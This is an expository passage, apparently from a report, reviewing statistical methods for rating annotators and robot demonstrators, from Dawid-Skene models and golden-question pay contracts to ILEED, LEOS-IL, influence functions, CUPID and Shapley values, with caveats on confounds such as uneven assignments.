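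To separate difficulty from ability, a company needs several people to label the same items, because with one label per item it cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Overlap within each group is not enough to compare groups. In many of these models, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the worker's ability minus the item's difficulty. Suppose two offices label separate batches. If the analyst adds one point to the ability of everyone in the first office and to the difficulty of every item in its batch, the predictions stay the same, so the analyst cannot tell whether the first office has better people or easier work. School districts have a similar problem when they compare teachers who work in different schools.

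According to the user's guide for the statistical software Stan, Dawid and Skene's model can be extended fairly easily to raters who skip some items. But a chain of shared items has to connect any two people the company wants to compare.

Chatbot users have no such chain. Some companies show users two answers to their own question and ask which is better, and no two users ask quite the same things. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models and checking how often each user picks the better model's. If $\eta$ is a user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin flips to 1 for full care, and $\mu$ is the share of that user's questions on which careful people would prefer the first model's answer, the user picks the first model with probability

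$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

A fully attentive user with $\mu = 0.6$ picks the first model 60 percent of the time. So does a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 whose questions the first model always answers better. No amount of data on these choices can distinguish the two users. In most of their analysis, Cai and Li avoid this problem by assuming that $\mu$ is the same for every user and that the company can estimate it from a few dozen labels by experts. This assumption makes an attentive user look inattentive if they mostly ask questions that both models answer equally well. Cai and Li suggest grouping users with similar questions when the assumption doesn't hold.

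### Test questions and strategic effort

Test questions do not require overlap, because the company already knows the answers. They are also a natural basis for pay, which gives annotators a reason to think about how much care is enough. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a contract that pays a base wage plus a bonus for passing a test of $n$ such questions. The company cannot see the annotator's effort. The annotator knows the contract and chooses the level of effort that best balances pay against work.

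Many annotators remain borderline cases however many questions the company adds to the test, because they adjust their effort to the contract. If their effort were fixed, the chance of failing someone comfortably above the cutoff would shrink exponentially with the number of questions, $n$. But an annotator who is almost certain to pass can save work by taking a little less care, and the longer the test, the closer to the cutoff they can safely go.

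A simplified calculation gives the rate. Suppose the company estimates effort $\theta$ from the test with a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ and pays the bonus if the estimate is above $c$. Let $x = \sqrt{n}\,(\theta - c)/\sigma$ be the annotator's safety margin in standard errors. A little more effort raises the chance of passing by $(\sqrt{n}/\sigma)\,\phi(x)$ per unit, where $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve. If the bonus is worth $B$ to the annotator and the last unit of effort costs $E'(\theta)$, the annotator stops where

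$$B\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\,\phi(x) = E'(\theta)$$

To get the same effort with a longer test, the company has to keep this equation true, so $\phi(x)$ must shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The bell curve falls so steeply that the margin $x$ then grows only like $\sqrt{\log n}$. The chance of failing through bad luck is roughly $\phi(x)/x$, which is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

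Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result can shrink this fast under general conditions, and that in some cases no pass-or-fail contract that gets the desired effort can make it shrink faster. Going from 10 to 100 questions divides this expression by about 4.5. An error rate that fell exponentially from 20 percent with 10 questions would be about one in ten million with 100.

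The test can still get the effort the company wants, but some people who make that effort will fail by chance, so the company has to pay enough to make the risk worthwhile. The shortfall from an ideal contract, in which the company could see effort directly, shrinks at the same slow rate. Paying in proportion to the share of correct answers reduces the shortfall to order $1/n$. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues prove that no other type of contract improves on that order. According to the golden-questions paper, however, proportional pay gives the company less direct control over how much effort annotators choose to make.

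The theory suggests two requirements for test questions:

- **Their answers must be certain.** If careful people split evenly on a question, the company can't tell a thoughtful choice from a coin flip.
- **They must look like the ordinary work.** Otherwise annotators can take care only on the test questions, and the results say nothing about the rest.

Liu and colleagues recommend using a few dozen to a hundred test questions. To find them with little effort, they use a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, and choose the pairs on which its predictions are most confident. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, these predictions matched the recorded labels for more than 90 percent of the most confident tenth of pairs. Experts can then remove unsuitable questions.

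The difficulty models imply that choosing the most certain questions helps detect carelessness but reveals little about who has the judgment to handle hard cases. These questions are usually easy, and nearly everyone who pays attention will get them right.

The experiment tested only whether realistic test questions identify careful annotators better than obvious test questions do. Liu and colleagues recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked each to choose the safer answer in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were test questions, and participants had to get both right to earn a bonus worth half the base pay. Half the participants saw test questions that looked like the other pairs, while the other half saw the same test questions with a note saying which answer to select to get the bonus. For one pair, the note told people to choose the more harmful answer,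 so someone following the main instruction would have failed.

| Test questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, among those who passed | Among those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The gap between the groups was only 4 points larger on the realistic questions. With seven ordinary pairs per person, chance alone gives that difference a standard error of at least 5 points, so the experiment is weak evidence that realistic questions work better. It also didn't vary the length of the test, so it doesn't show how strategic effort responds to more questions.

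### Whose answer counts as correct?

For a preference question, the company has to decide what counts as a correct answer before it can score anyone. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Under the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers and should choose what the designers would have chosen. Under the evidence model, they provide information about something else, such as whether an answer is true or what a community finds offensive. Under the authority model, their choices count because they represent the public.

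A test question with an answer written by the designers suits only the extension model. OpenAI applied that approach to annotators for InstructGPT in 2022, and its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences. As part of their screening, they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Anthropic's researchers reported in a paper that year that they did not filter workers by agreement and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a few who did very poor work.

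A 75 percent cutoff can be hard to meet when tastes differ. *How Humans Help LLMs* treats a careful annotator and a careful designer as random draws from the population. Under that assumption, they agree 75 percent of the time only when about 85 percent of people prefer the same answer. On more contested questions, most careful annotators would fall below the cutoff, and those who passed would disproportionately share the designers' taste. This selection is sensible for a company that wants its own policy applied, but Coyne calls such screening self-defeating for a company that wants to know what the public thinks.

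Agreement between annotators is a reasonable sign of quality when everyone is judging the same fact, but if annotators represent a divided public, their disagreement is part of what the company is trying to measure. Dawid and Skene's method would treat a minority's consistent preferences as errors.

*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes comparing annotators with themselves instead, by repeating a question later and checking whether the person gives the same answer. This doesn't penalize unusual tastes, but it assumes that a careful person has stable preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often lack stable preferences. One annotator gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests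 for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, the same annotator's ratings of two prompts that meant the same thing differed by more than 15 points 29 percent of the time. Characteristics such as demographics and ideology did little to predict who was inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues report that people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, so a company that treated every inconsistency as carelessness would punish some people for having no settled view on a question.

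Removing inconsistent annotators can also change what a model learns. Annotators who were more consistent than average rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did, and filtering out the most inconsistent people flipped the majority's harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts. The filtered labels aren't necessarily better, since part of the pattern could come from people who rate nearly everything close to 100 and so have little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the trained model.

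Consistency checks also miss differences in interpretation. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive can both be perfectly consistent. A skill score would not reveal this difference, though clearer instructions might fix it.

### From labels to demonstrations

The overlap problem is harder with demonstrators. A company can give the same photograph to ten annotators, but two demonstrators steering a robot through the same task soon put it in different positions, so they face different decisions.

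Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, adapted the annotation models to this problem. Their method, ILEED, learns a policy and the demonstrators' expertise together. It gives demonstrator $i$ an expertise $\rho_i(s)$ between 0 and 1 in each situation $s$. When there are $|A|$ possible actions, the chance that the demonstrator takes action $a$ is

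$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. With four actions, one of them clearly best, a demonstrator with an expertise of 0.6 chooses it 70 percent of the time: 60 percent through skill and 10 percent through luck. ILEED searches for the policy and the expertise levels that make the recorded actions most likely, and so gives less weight to people whose actions look random.

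The researchers tested ILEED on recordings of six people who used a robot arm to place a nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of better and worse operators, policies trained with ILEED succeeded 66.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 61.6 percent for the strongest ordinary imitation method. With all six operators' data, the two methods tied at 78 percent. A test on chess endgames provides better evidence about ILEED's skill estimates, because chess players have independent skill ratings. The researchers divided players into five groups by rating, and ILEED put the groups in the right order. But the estimates were close together, rising from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, and the top two groups differed by only 0.0001.

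People's mistakes are rarely random, so ILEED could rate a consistent bad habit, such as always gripping a cup too high, as skill, especially if several novices share it. Its mathematical guarantees also assume that every demonstrator has some chance of reaching every situation. The robot and chess tests used a single expertise level per person or group because letting expertise vary by situation had not improved the results. Varying it helped only in a simulation where each demonstrator was an expert at a different task.

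### Predicting who produced each action

A newer method, LEOS-IL, allows for consistent bad habits. Its developers, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, assume that every recorded pair of a situation and an action comes from either a good policy or a poor one, and that all demonstrators draw on the same two policies:

$$\rho_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\,\rho^{*}(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\,\rho^{\text{sub}}(s,a)$$

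Here $\rho_i(s,a)$ is how often action $a$ in situation $s$ appears in demonstrator $i$'s data, and $\rho^{*}$ and $\rho^{\text{sub}}$ are the corresponding frequencies for the good and the poor policy. The demonstrator's expertise $\alpha_i$ is the share of their data that comes from the good policy.

The records show who performed each action, but nobody has labeled the actions as good or poor. LEOS-IL trains a model to predict which demonstrator produced each action. Suppose demonstrators A and B provide equal amounts of data and have expertise levels of 0.8 and 0.2. A will have produced 80 percent of the actions that only the good policy takes and 20 percent of those that only the poor policy takes. The model's prediction of who acted can therefore be used to estimate how good the action was.

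The method isn't given the expertise levels in advance, so it alternates between two estimates, much as Dawid and Skene's does. It starts with random expertise levels, uses them to score every action, sets each person's expertise to the share of their actions that score as good, and repeats. If everyone ends up with nearly the same expertise, it starts again.

The calculation can also reverse the results, labeling the good policy as poor and ranking the best demonstrator last, because the reversed results fit the data equally well. Annotation models avoid this by assuming that people are right more often than wrong. Pan and colleagues instead ask an expert to check five actions, and flip all the labels if most of the five are wrong. Checking a single action worked about as well.

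LEOS-IL then trains a policy in simulation, rewarding it for actions that score well. The scoring model continues to learn during this training. Pan and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, each with six artificial demonstrators. The table gives the full range across robots, except in the last two rows, which show scores for Ant, a four-legged robot.

| | Expertise from 0.1 to 0.9 | Expertise from 0.05 to 0.15 |
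|---|---|---|
| Share of actions labeled good that really were, before practice | Above 99% | 43% to 79% |
| The same share after practice | Above 99% | 88% to 99.9% |
| Ant's score with LEOS-IL | 6,085 | 5,932 |
| Ant's score with the best other method trained on the same mixed data | 1,744 | 1,473 |

The trained policies were good in both tests, but the ratings of the demonstrators were accurate only in the first. In that test, where expertise ranged widely, the errors in the estimated levels were below 0.004. In the second, where all the demonstrators were poor, the errors ranged from about 0.03 to 0.13, which is large compared with true levels between 0.05 and 0.15. The method depends on differences between people, so it has little information to use when a company's demonstrators are all about equally skilled.

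These results also come from data that fit the assumptions by design. Pan and colleagues created each demonstrator by mixing actions from a fully trained policy with actions from an early version of it. Real people differ in habits, equipment and assignments, and a model that predicts who acted will use any of these differences.

### Harder assignments that look like poor skill

The mixture equation assumes that demonstrators differ only in expertise. Suppose a manager gives A the clear tables and B the cluttered ones. The model will learn that every action at a cluttered table comes from B. In the earlier example, even the worst action came from A 20 percent of the time, so A's share of zero at cluttered tables looks like a sign of extremely poor work. LEOS-IL can then mark B's actions there as poor even if they were perfect. B's rating then falls, because B's expertise is the share of B's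 actions that score as good. The expert's checks may not help, because flipping every label would still leave the actions divided by clutter instead of quality.

The mathematics shows where the error enters. If $d_i(s)$ is how often demonstrator $i$ faces situation $s$, the data really follow

$$\rho_i(s,a) = d_i(s)\,\bigl[\alpha_i\,\pi^{*}(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha_i)\,\pi^{\text{sub}}(a \mid s)\bigr]$$

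where $\pi^{*}$ and $\pi^{\text{sub}}$ are the good and the poor policy's choices in a given situation. LEOS-IL has no term for $d_i(s)$, so it treats differences in assignments as differences in skill. Lagging video could have a similar effect, because it leaves recognizable corrections in the movements of whoever has to use it.

ILEED is less prone to this error because it models only the action a person takes in a given situation, not how often the situation occurs. But if it gives each person a single expertise level, it will still underrate someone who faces situations where mistakes are more likely.

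One possible correction for LEOS-IL is to train a second model that predicts the demonstrator from the situation alone. Dividing the first model's prediction by the second's cancels $d_i(s)$ and leaves only the choice of action. This works only where several people have faced the same kind of situation. If only B works at cluttered tables, both models will give B a probability of 1 there, and we cannot tell from the records how A would have done.

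## Experiments that trace model performance to individual demonstrations and labels

Expertise models rate people by comparing their labels or actions with other people's. A developer who has trained a model on those labels or actions can also measure how each person's data affected the model. The simplest way is to retrain the model without one person's data and compare the results.

### Retraining without one person's data

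Let $D$ be all the training data, $S_j$ the part that person $j$ produced, and $f$ the performance of a model trained on a given set of data. The person's contribution is

$$\Delta_j = f(D) - f(D \setminus S_j)$$

Retraining a model without one person's data and comparing it with the original requires no assumptions about how skilled people behave, because both models are real. But it takes one extra training run per person. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) did this for the 380 crowdworkers behind MultiNLI, a set of about 393,000 sentence pairs that agree, contradict each other or do neither. Retraining that many times was practical because the model was very simple, but it would not be practical for a large language model.

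Retraining is also noisy. Two training runs on identical data give different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are partly random. If performance varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the developer averages $R$ runs with the person's data and $R$ without, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$$

Suppose a robot's success rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across training runs, and one demonstrator's data raise the average by half a point. To estimate that gain with a standard error of a quarter of a point, the developer needs 288 runs with the data and 288 without. The runs on the full data can be reused for other demonstrators, but each additional demonstrator requires another 288 runs without their data. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) likewise estimates that a direct measurement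 takes hundreds of retrainings with and without the data.

With few training runs, estimates of each example's effect can be almost pure noise. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) reports an experiment that ranked training images by the effect of leaving each one out, in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average correlation between the rankings was about 0.001. One person's work is a much bigger share of the data than one image, so its effect should be easier to detect, but with a team of hundreds, noise is still a problem, if a smaller one.

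Even perfectly measured effects may not show who contributed more. Panda and colleagues give an example in which removing one item always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The average effects are equal, but a developer who trains once should remove the first item, while one who trains many times and keeps the best model should remove the second.

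### Influence functions

Influence functions avoid the retraining. They calculate what would happen if an example counted for slightly less, then extrapolate to removing it completely.

Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss, a measure of error, over $N$ examples. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of example $i$'s loss, which describes how that loss responds to small changes in the parameters. Let $H$ be the curvature of the average loss, which describes how strongly the whole dataset resists such changes. Removing example $i$ shifts the parameters by about $H^{-1}g_i/N$, and the resulting change in any smooth measure $f$ of the model is

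$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of $f$. The estimated effect of removing a group is usually the sum of its members' effects.

A one-parameter model shows how good the approximation is. Suppose five people estimate a length as 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the model learns the average, 6. With squared error, the formula predicts that removing the person who answered $z_i$ changes the average by $(6 - z_i)/5$.

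| Answers removed | New average | Actual change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | −1 | −0.8 |
| 8 and 10 | 4 | −2 | −1.2 |

The predictions have the right sign and order, but they are too small, and the shortfall grows with the share of data removed.

Koh and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They compared each MultiNLI crowdworker's predicted effect on the model with the actual effect measured by retraining, and found rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the type of text. This is the best evidence that influence functions can rank people by their contribution to a model. But the model was only 50 percent accurate on a task with three possible answers, and its training had a single best solution, which large neural networks lack. They also constructed cases in which the predicted and actual effects were unrelated.

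Randomness in training affects influence scores in neural networks. Panda and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and found that the same image scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later. Their method, f-INE, measures how easily models trained with the data can be distinguished from models trained without it. In the standard case, the score is the difference between the two average results divided by the standard deviation across runs. The demonstrator who added half a point would score 0.5/3, or about 0.17, which is too small to notice in a single run.

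### CUPID: from trial runs back to demonstrations

Robots pose an extra difficulty. A policy learns to copy demonstrated actions, but its developer wants it to complete the task, and a policy that copies more accurately does not always succeed more often. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, therefore trace success and failure themselves back to the demonstrations. Their method has five steps:

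1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it $m$ times and score each trial +1 for success or −1 for failure.
3. For every action the robot took, use an influence function to estimate how much each step of each demonstration raised or lowered the probability of that action.
4. Add up these influences for each demonstration, multiply them by the trial's score, and average over the trials.
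5. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores, or add new ones with the highest, and train again.

The score of demonstration $\xi$ is

$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{R_i}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_i}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\bigl((s',a'),(s,a)\bigr)$$

where $\tau_i$ is the sequence of situations and actions in trial $i$, $R_i$ is its score, $T$ is its length, and $\Psi_a$ is the influence of one demonstrated action on one action in the trial. The calculation needs no model of the robot's surroundings, because giving a demonstration more weight changes how likely the robot is to choose each action but not what happens when it does.

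In the box-tucking experiment, a robot arm had to push a recycling bin under a shelf. In two-thirds of the demonstrations, the arm slid the bin into place, and in the rest it picked the bin up and repositioned it first. Before the trials, Agia and colleagues shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding became unreliable. The policy slid the bin in every trial and always failed.

CUPID can score demonstrations using only failed trials. Suppose the sliding demonstrations had an influence of +3 on the actions in a failed trial, and the lifting demonstrations had an influence of −1. Multiplying these by the trial's score of −1 gives −3 for sliding and +1 for lifting. Policies retrained on data selected this way succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of trials, about as often as policies trained on data chosen by someone who knew which strategy would work.

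In the bookshelf experiment, the robot had to pull out a book, using a different motion if another book was stacked on top. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but one usually appeared with a white background. The policy partly learned to choose the motion by the background, and it succeeded in only 44 percent of trials with a white background. After curation with CUPID, it succeeded in 84 percent. Each percentage comes from 25 trials, so the standard error on the 84 percent is about 7 points. The improvements are too large to be luck, but a 4-point difference, such as 84 versus 88 percent, is a single trial.

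Agia and colleagues also compared CUPID's choices with human quality labels on simulated tasks from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). For each dataset, six operators recorded 50 demonstrations each. Mandlekar's team grouped the operators by experience into a "better", an "okay" and a "worse" pair, so the labels were ratings of people rather than of individual demonstrations.

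The data with the best labels did not always train the best policy. When the researchers removed demonstrations, a competing method kept the data with the highest labels, yet policies trained on CUPID's selection did as well or better. A version of CUPID that also penalized erratic demonstrations beat selection by the labels in three of five comparisons. An operator's experience is therefore an imperfect guide to the value of the data, much as calculus grades at the Air Force Academy were a poor guide to which professors helped students in later courses. Experience was still relevant on a real knot-tying task that required precision, where low-quality demonstrations appeared to harm the policy and penalizing erratic ones helped.

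The rankings stabilized after 25 to 50 trial runs on two of the simulated tasks, and after 50 to 100 on a harder task with two robot arms. A laboratory can manage that many runs, though the influence calculations take about as much computation as training the policy. Choosing which demonstrations to keep requires less precision than rating people, because a developer only needs to rank most of the helpful demonstrations above most of the harmful ones.

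Rating the people who slid the bin by these scores would also be unfair. Their demonstrations all succeeded, and they could not have known that someone would later change the bin's weight. In the bookshelf task, a person could score badly for performing the correct motion in front of the wrong background. Removing those demonstrations improved the policy, but the fault was in how the dataset had been put together.

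### Metrics based on how a demonstration looks

Many curation methods avoid trial runs and score demonstrations by their appearance, such as smoothness of movement. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested seven such metrics on a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up an object and carries it to a goal. Bedi used a script to produce clean demonstrations, then gave 40 percent of them either subtle defects (shaky movements, tremors, detours and recordings cut short) or a structural defect, in which the gripper opened too early and dropped the object on the way.

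Bedi measured detection by the chance that a clean demonstration scores higher than a defective one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the metric tends to score defective demonstrations higher. For each metric, Bedi also trained policies on 150 demonstrations sampled from those the metric kept. The table gives these policies' success rates for the structural defect.

| Metric | Detects subtle defects | Detects early release | Policy success after filtering for early release |
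|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the nearest demonstrations | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48% |
| Agreement with the typical path | 0.53 | 0.76 | 37% |
| Unusual action statistics | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35% |
| Length | 0.63 | 0.50 | 39% |
| Variety of actions | 0.00 | 0.47 | 31% |
| Combination of action features | 0.00 | 0.29 | 32% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27% |
| No filtering | | | 36% |
| Only clean demonstrations | | | 63% |

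Smoothness and the combined score scored most demonstrations that dropped the object higher than the clean ones. For subtle defects, the variety metric got almost every comparison backward, because shaking and tremors make the actions more varied, which raises the score. Good detection did not guarantee a good policy. The first two metrics in the table both detected early releases reasonably well, but only the first clearly improved the policy, and it closed less than half of the gap to clean data.

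Bedi suggests that the two kinds of defect affect the policy differently because imitation averages over demonstrations. Random shaking in different directions mostly cancels out, but opening the gripper at the wrong moment is the same mistake each time, so the policy learns it.

The audit covers only one simple simulation, one type of policy and artificial defects, with three random seeds and 50 trials per policy. The policies that did worse than no filtering did so by margins that chance could explain. Bedi also chose the defects so that one would show up in the actions and the other mainly in the path, which partly explains why metrics that use only the actions missed the early releases. A company could catch early releases by checking whether the object reached the goal. However, the detection results varied little between seeds, and they are a good reason not to rate demonstrators by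 smoothness alone.

*Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) followed three robot operators over repeated trials and found that those who received immediate feedback from an automatic quality score tended to complete more tasks and make fewer detected errors. These results concern the operators' performance, so here too a better score does not show that their recordings would train a better policy.

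### Quality over Quantity

If a developer already has a few good demonstrations, it can use them instead of trial runs. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, score each demonstrated action by whether learning from it would also help the policy reproduce an action in a small validation set of good demonstrations:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a')\in V}\; g(s',a')^{\top} g(s,a)$$

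Here $V$ is the validation set, and $g(s,a)$ is the direction in which the policy's parameters would move to make action $a$ more likely in situation $s$, scaled to length 1. An action scores high if it would push the parameters in the same direction as some action in $V$. The formula leaves out the curvature term $H$ to save computation. It uses the maximum rather than the average because a good grasping movement should not score lower for being unlike the movements that open a door. A demonstration's score is the average over its actions.

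Lee and colleagues tested this on 100 recordings of a real robot arm grasping a banana, 40 of which were failures. They used 10 successful demonstrations as the validation set, and 84 percent of the actions they kept came from successful recordings. The policy trained on those actions succeeded 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 56.7 percent for the best competing method. In a simulation with equal numbers of successes and failures, the figures were 99.2 and 76 percent.

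These tests were easier than rating skilled workers. Both mainly involved removing failed attempts, which a supervisor could often do by watching the recordings. The researchers also chose to keep as many demonstrations as there were true successes, a number a company might not know.

Another of their experiments included no failed demonstrations. The robot had to learn to move a banana from 80 demonstrations that used a peach, a mango, a snack and a pack of gum instead. After training on the highest-scoring half, it succeeded 93.3 percent of the time. The scores here measured relevance to the banana task, so someone who handled the snack perfectly could rank below someone who handled the mango less skillfully.

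Lee and colleagues repeated this ranking with three random seeds. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings from 0 to 1, was 0.77, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.66 between two runs. This is far higher than the near-zero correlations for single images, though some demonstrations still moved considerably in the ranking. All three rankings used the same recordings, so they show how much chance in training affects the scores, but not whether a demonstrator's work is equally good from week to week.

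### Finding biased preference labels

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies similar calculations to the preference labels used to train reward models. Annotators may favor an answer because it is longer or flatters the user, and the reward model can learn the same bias.

Min and colleagues took 15,000 labels from a public Anthropic dataset and introduced biases by flipping 6.6 percent of them to favor longer answers in one experiment and 4.2 percent to favor flattery in another. For each bias, they built a validation set of comparisons in which the better answer was short or free of flattery, respectively. They then flagged the training labels that, according to the influence function, increased the reward model's error on that set.

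On the scale used in Bedi's audit, the method scored 0.80 at detecting length bias and 0.71 at detecting flattery, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods. It also did better than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but those models date from 2024, and current ones might do much better.

The researchers also looked for length bias in the original, unflipped labels. People reviewed the 100 labels scored as most harmful and 100 random ones.

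| Reviewers' verdict | Most harmful scores | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 47 | 13 |
| Correct label | 38 | 69 |
| Tie | 15 | 18 |

A flagged label was therefore more than three times as likely to be wrong as a random one. The method is useful for choosing which labels to check, but not for penalizing annotators automatically, because reviewers found no error in 53 of the 100 flagged labels.

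The results depend heavily on the validation set. As few as 50 examples were enough, but when Min and colleagues drew them from a different preference dataset, detection fell from 0.80 to 0.62. The validation set also reflects the developer's taste, as test questions do, so an annotator who sincerely prefers detailed answers can look biased.

Another experiment used influence scores to teach a simulated labeler, Bob, to judge answers as a simulated expert, Alice, would. Each was a set of four weights on qualities such as correctness and length. Bob's labels moved closer to Alice's, but the experiment does not show how a real annotator would respond to the feedback.

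### From scores for examples to ratings for people

A model's performance depends jointly on everyone's data, so adding up the scores of everything a person produced can misrate that person. In an invented example, A, B and C are equally skilled demonstrators, and a robot's test is half lifting cups and half opening doors. A and B both demonstrate lifting cups, though the data from either one would be enough, and only C demonstrates opening doors.

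| Training data from | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 90% |
| B and C (without A) | 90% |
| A and C (without B) | 90% |
| A and B (without C) | 45% |
| C only | 45% |

Measuring contributions by leaving out one person at a time can give good work a score near zero because someone else did the same work. By this measure, A and B each contribute zero and C contributes 45 points. Yet if the company dismissed both A and B because of their scores, the success rate would fall by half.

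The Shapley value, from game theory, is an alternative that averages a person's contribution over every possible group of colleagues. If a robot with no data never succeeds, A and B get 22.5 points each and C gets 45. The points now add up to 90, but C still gets twice as many as A or B, who are equally skilled, because nobody else demonstrated doors. Exact Shapley values for 20 people would require training on more than a million combinations of their data. In the image experiment in *Data Banzhaf*, Shapley rankings from different runs had a correlation of only about 0.038.

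Influence functions have a related problem, which is that they can give nearly identical examples too much credit. Suppose a model's only parameter is 0 and should be 1, and its loss is half the squared distance from 1, so the loss starts at 0.5. Two nearly identical examples would each move the parameter by 0.6. Adding either one reduces the loss by 0.42, and adding the other as well reduces it by only 0.06 more. A standard influence function credits each example with a reduction of 0.6, for a total of 1.2, which is more than twice the starting loss.

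Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for this with a term for every pair of examples. The estimated change in the loss from adding a group $S$ is

$$\hat{I}(S) = \sum_{i\in S} I_i + \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{k\in S}\kappa_{ik}$$

where $I_i$ is the ordinary score of example $i$, negative if the example helps. The term $\kappa_{ik}$ is positive when examples $i$ and $k$ affect the model in similar ways, which reduces the group's estimated benefit. It is negative when they work in opposite directions, as similar examples with different labels often do. In the one-parameter model, this formula gives exactly the right answer of 0.48.

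To see how much the correction matters, Heo and colleagues selected 5 percent of about 270,000 training examples for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each of seven tests.

| How they chose the examples | Average score on seven tests | Score on school math problems |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Highest individual influence scores | 57.3 | 19.4 |
| Influence scores corrected for interactions | 66.9 | 52.7 |

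Choosing the examples with the best individual scores did worse than choosing at random on six of the seven tests. In smaller experiments, the researchers removed groups of similar examples, retrained the models and found that summed scores sometimes had almost no correlation with the real effects. The researchers chose difficult groups on purpose, so this result doesn't contradict the high correlations for MultiNLI crowdworkers. But one person's work often has a consistent style or covers one kind of task, which may make it more like these groups than like a random sample.

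The value of a person's data also depends on the model trained on it. Mandlekar and colleagues trained two kinds of robot policy to place a nut on a rod. One responds only to the current situation, and the other also has a memory of what came before.

| Training data | Policy without memory | Policy with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Better pair of operators | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Worse pair | 22.0% | 39.3% |
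| Both pairs | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Adding the worse pair's demonstrations lowered success by 12 points for the policy without memory and raised it by about 7 points for the policy with memory. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and the increase is less certain than the decrease. Still, a company that had dismissed the worse pair because of the first result might have lost data that would have been useful after it changed its model. Some of what the scores measure does carry over between models, since Agia and colleagues found that demonstrations CUPID had selected for small policies also improved a much larger general-purpose robot model.

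Changing the test can also reverse a rating. In MultiNLI, crowdworkers who improved the model on fiction and face-to-face conversation tended to make it worse on travel guides, government documents and letters, or the other way around. A worker's overall score would therefore depend on how much of each type of text the developer put in the test.

The number of examples a MultiNLI worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence. But when Koh and colleagues studied 28 automatic rules for labeling medical text, they found that rules that labeled more examples had more influence, while more accurate rules did not. Each rule could give only one kind of label, so removing a rule that labeled many examples changed the balance between positive and negative examples. An annotator who is mostly assigned abusive comments could have a large influence for the same reason, regardless of skill.

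Finally, a person's score depends on how much similar data the developer already has. On the easiest simulated task in the CUPID study, about 15 percent of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance, so most of the others could have been excellent and still added nothing. On the nut-and-rod task, removing almost any demonstrations made the policy worse, so the same operator could look dispensable on the easiest task and valuable on this one.

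These dependencies are acceptable when a developer wants to know which data to buy or keep for a particular model, but they are errors when a manager treats the score as a measure of skill. A person's skill should not change when a colleague records the same task or an engineer replaces the policy.

### Predicting a person's next batch

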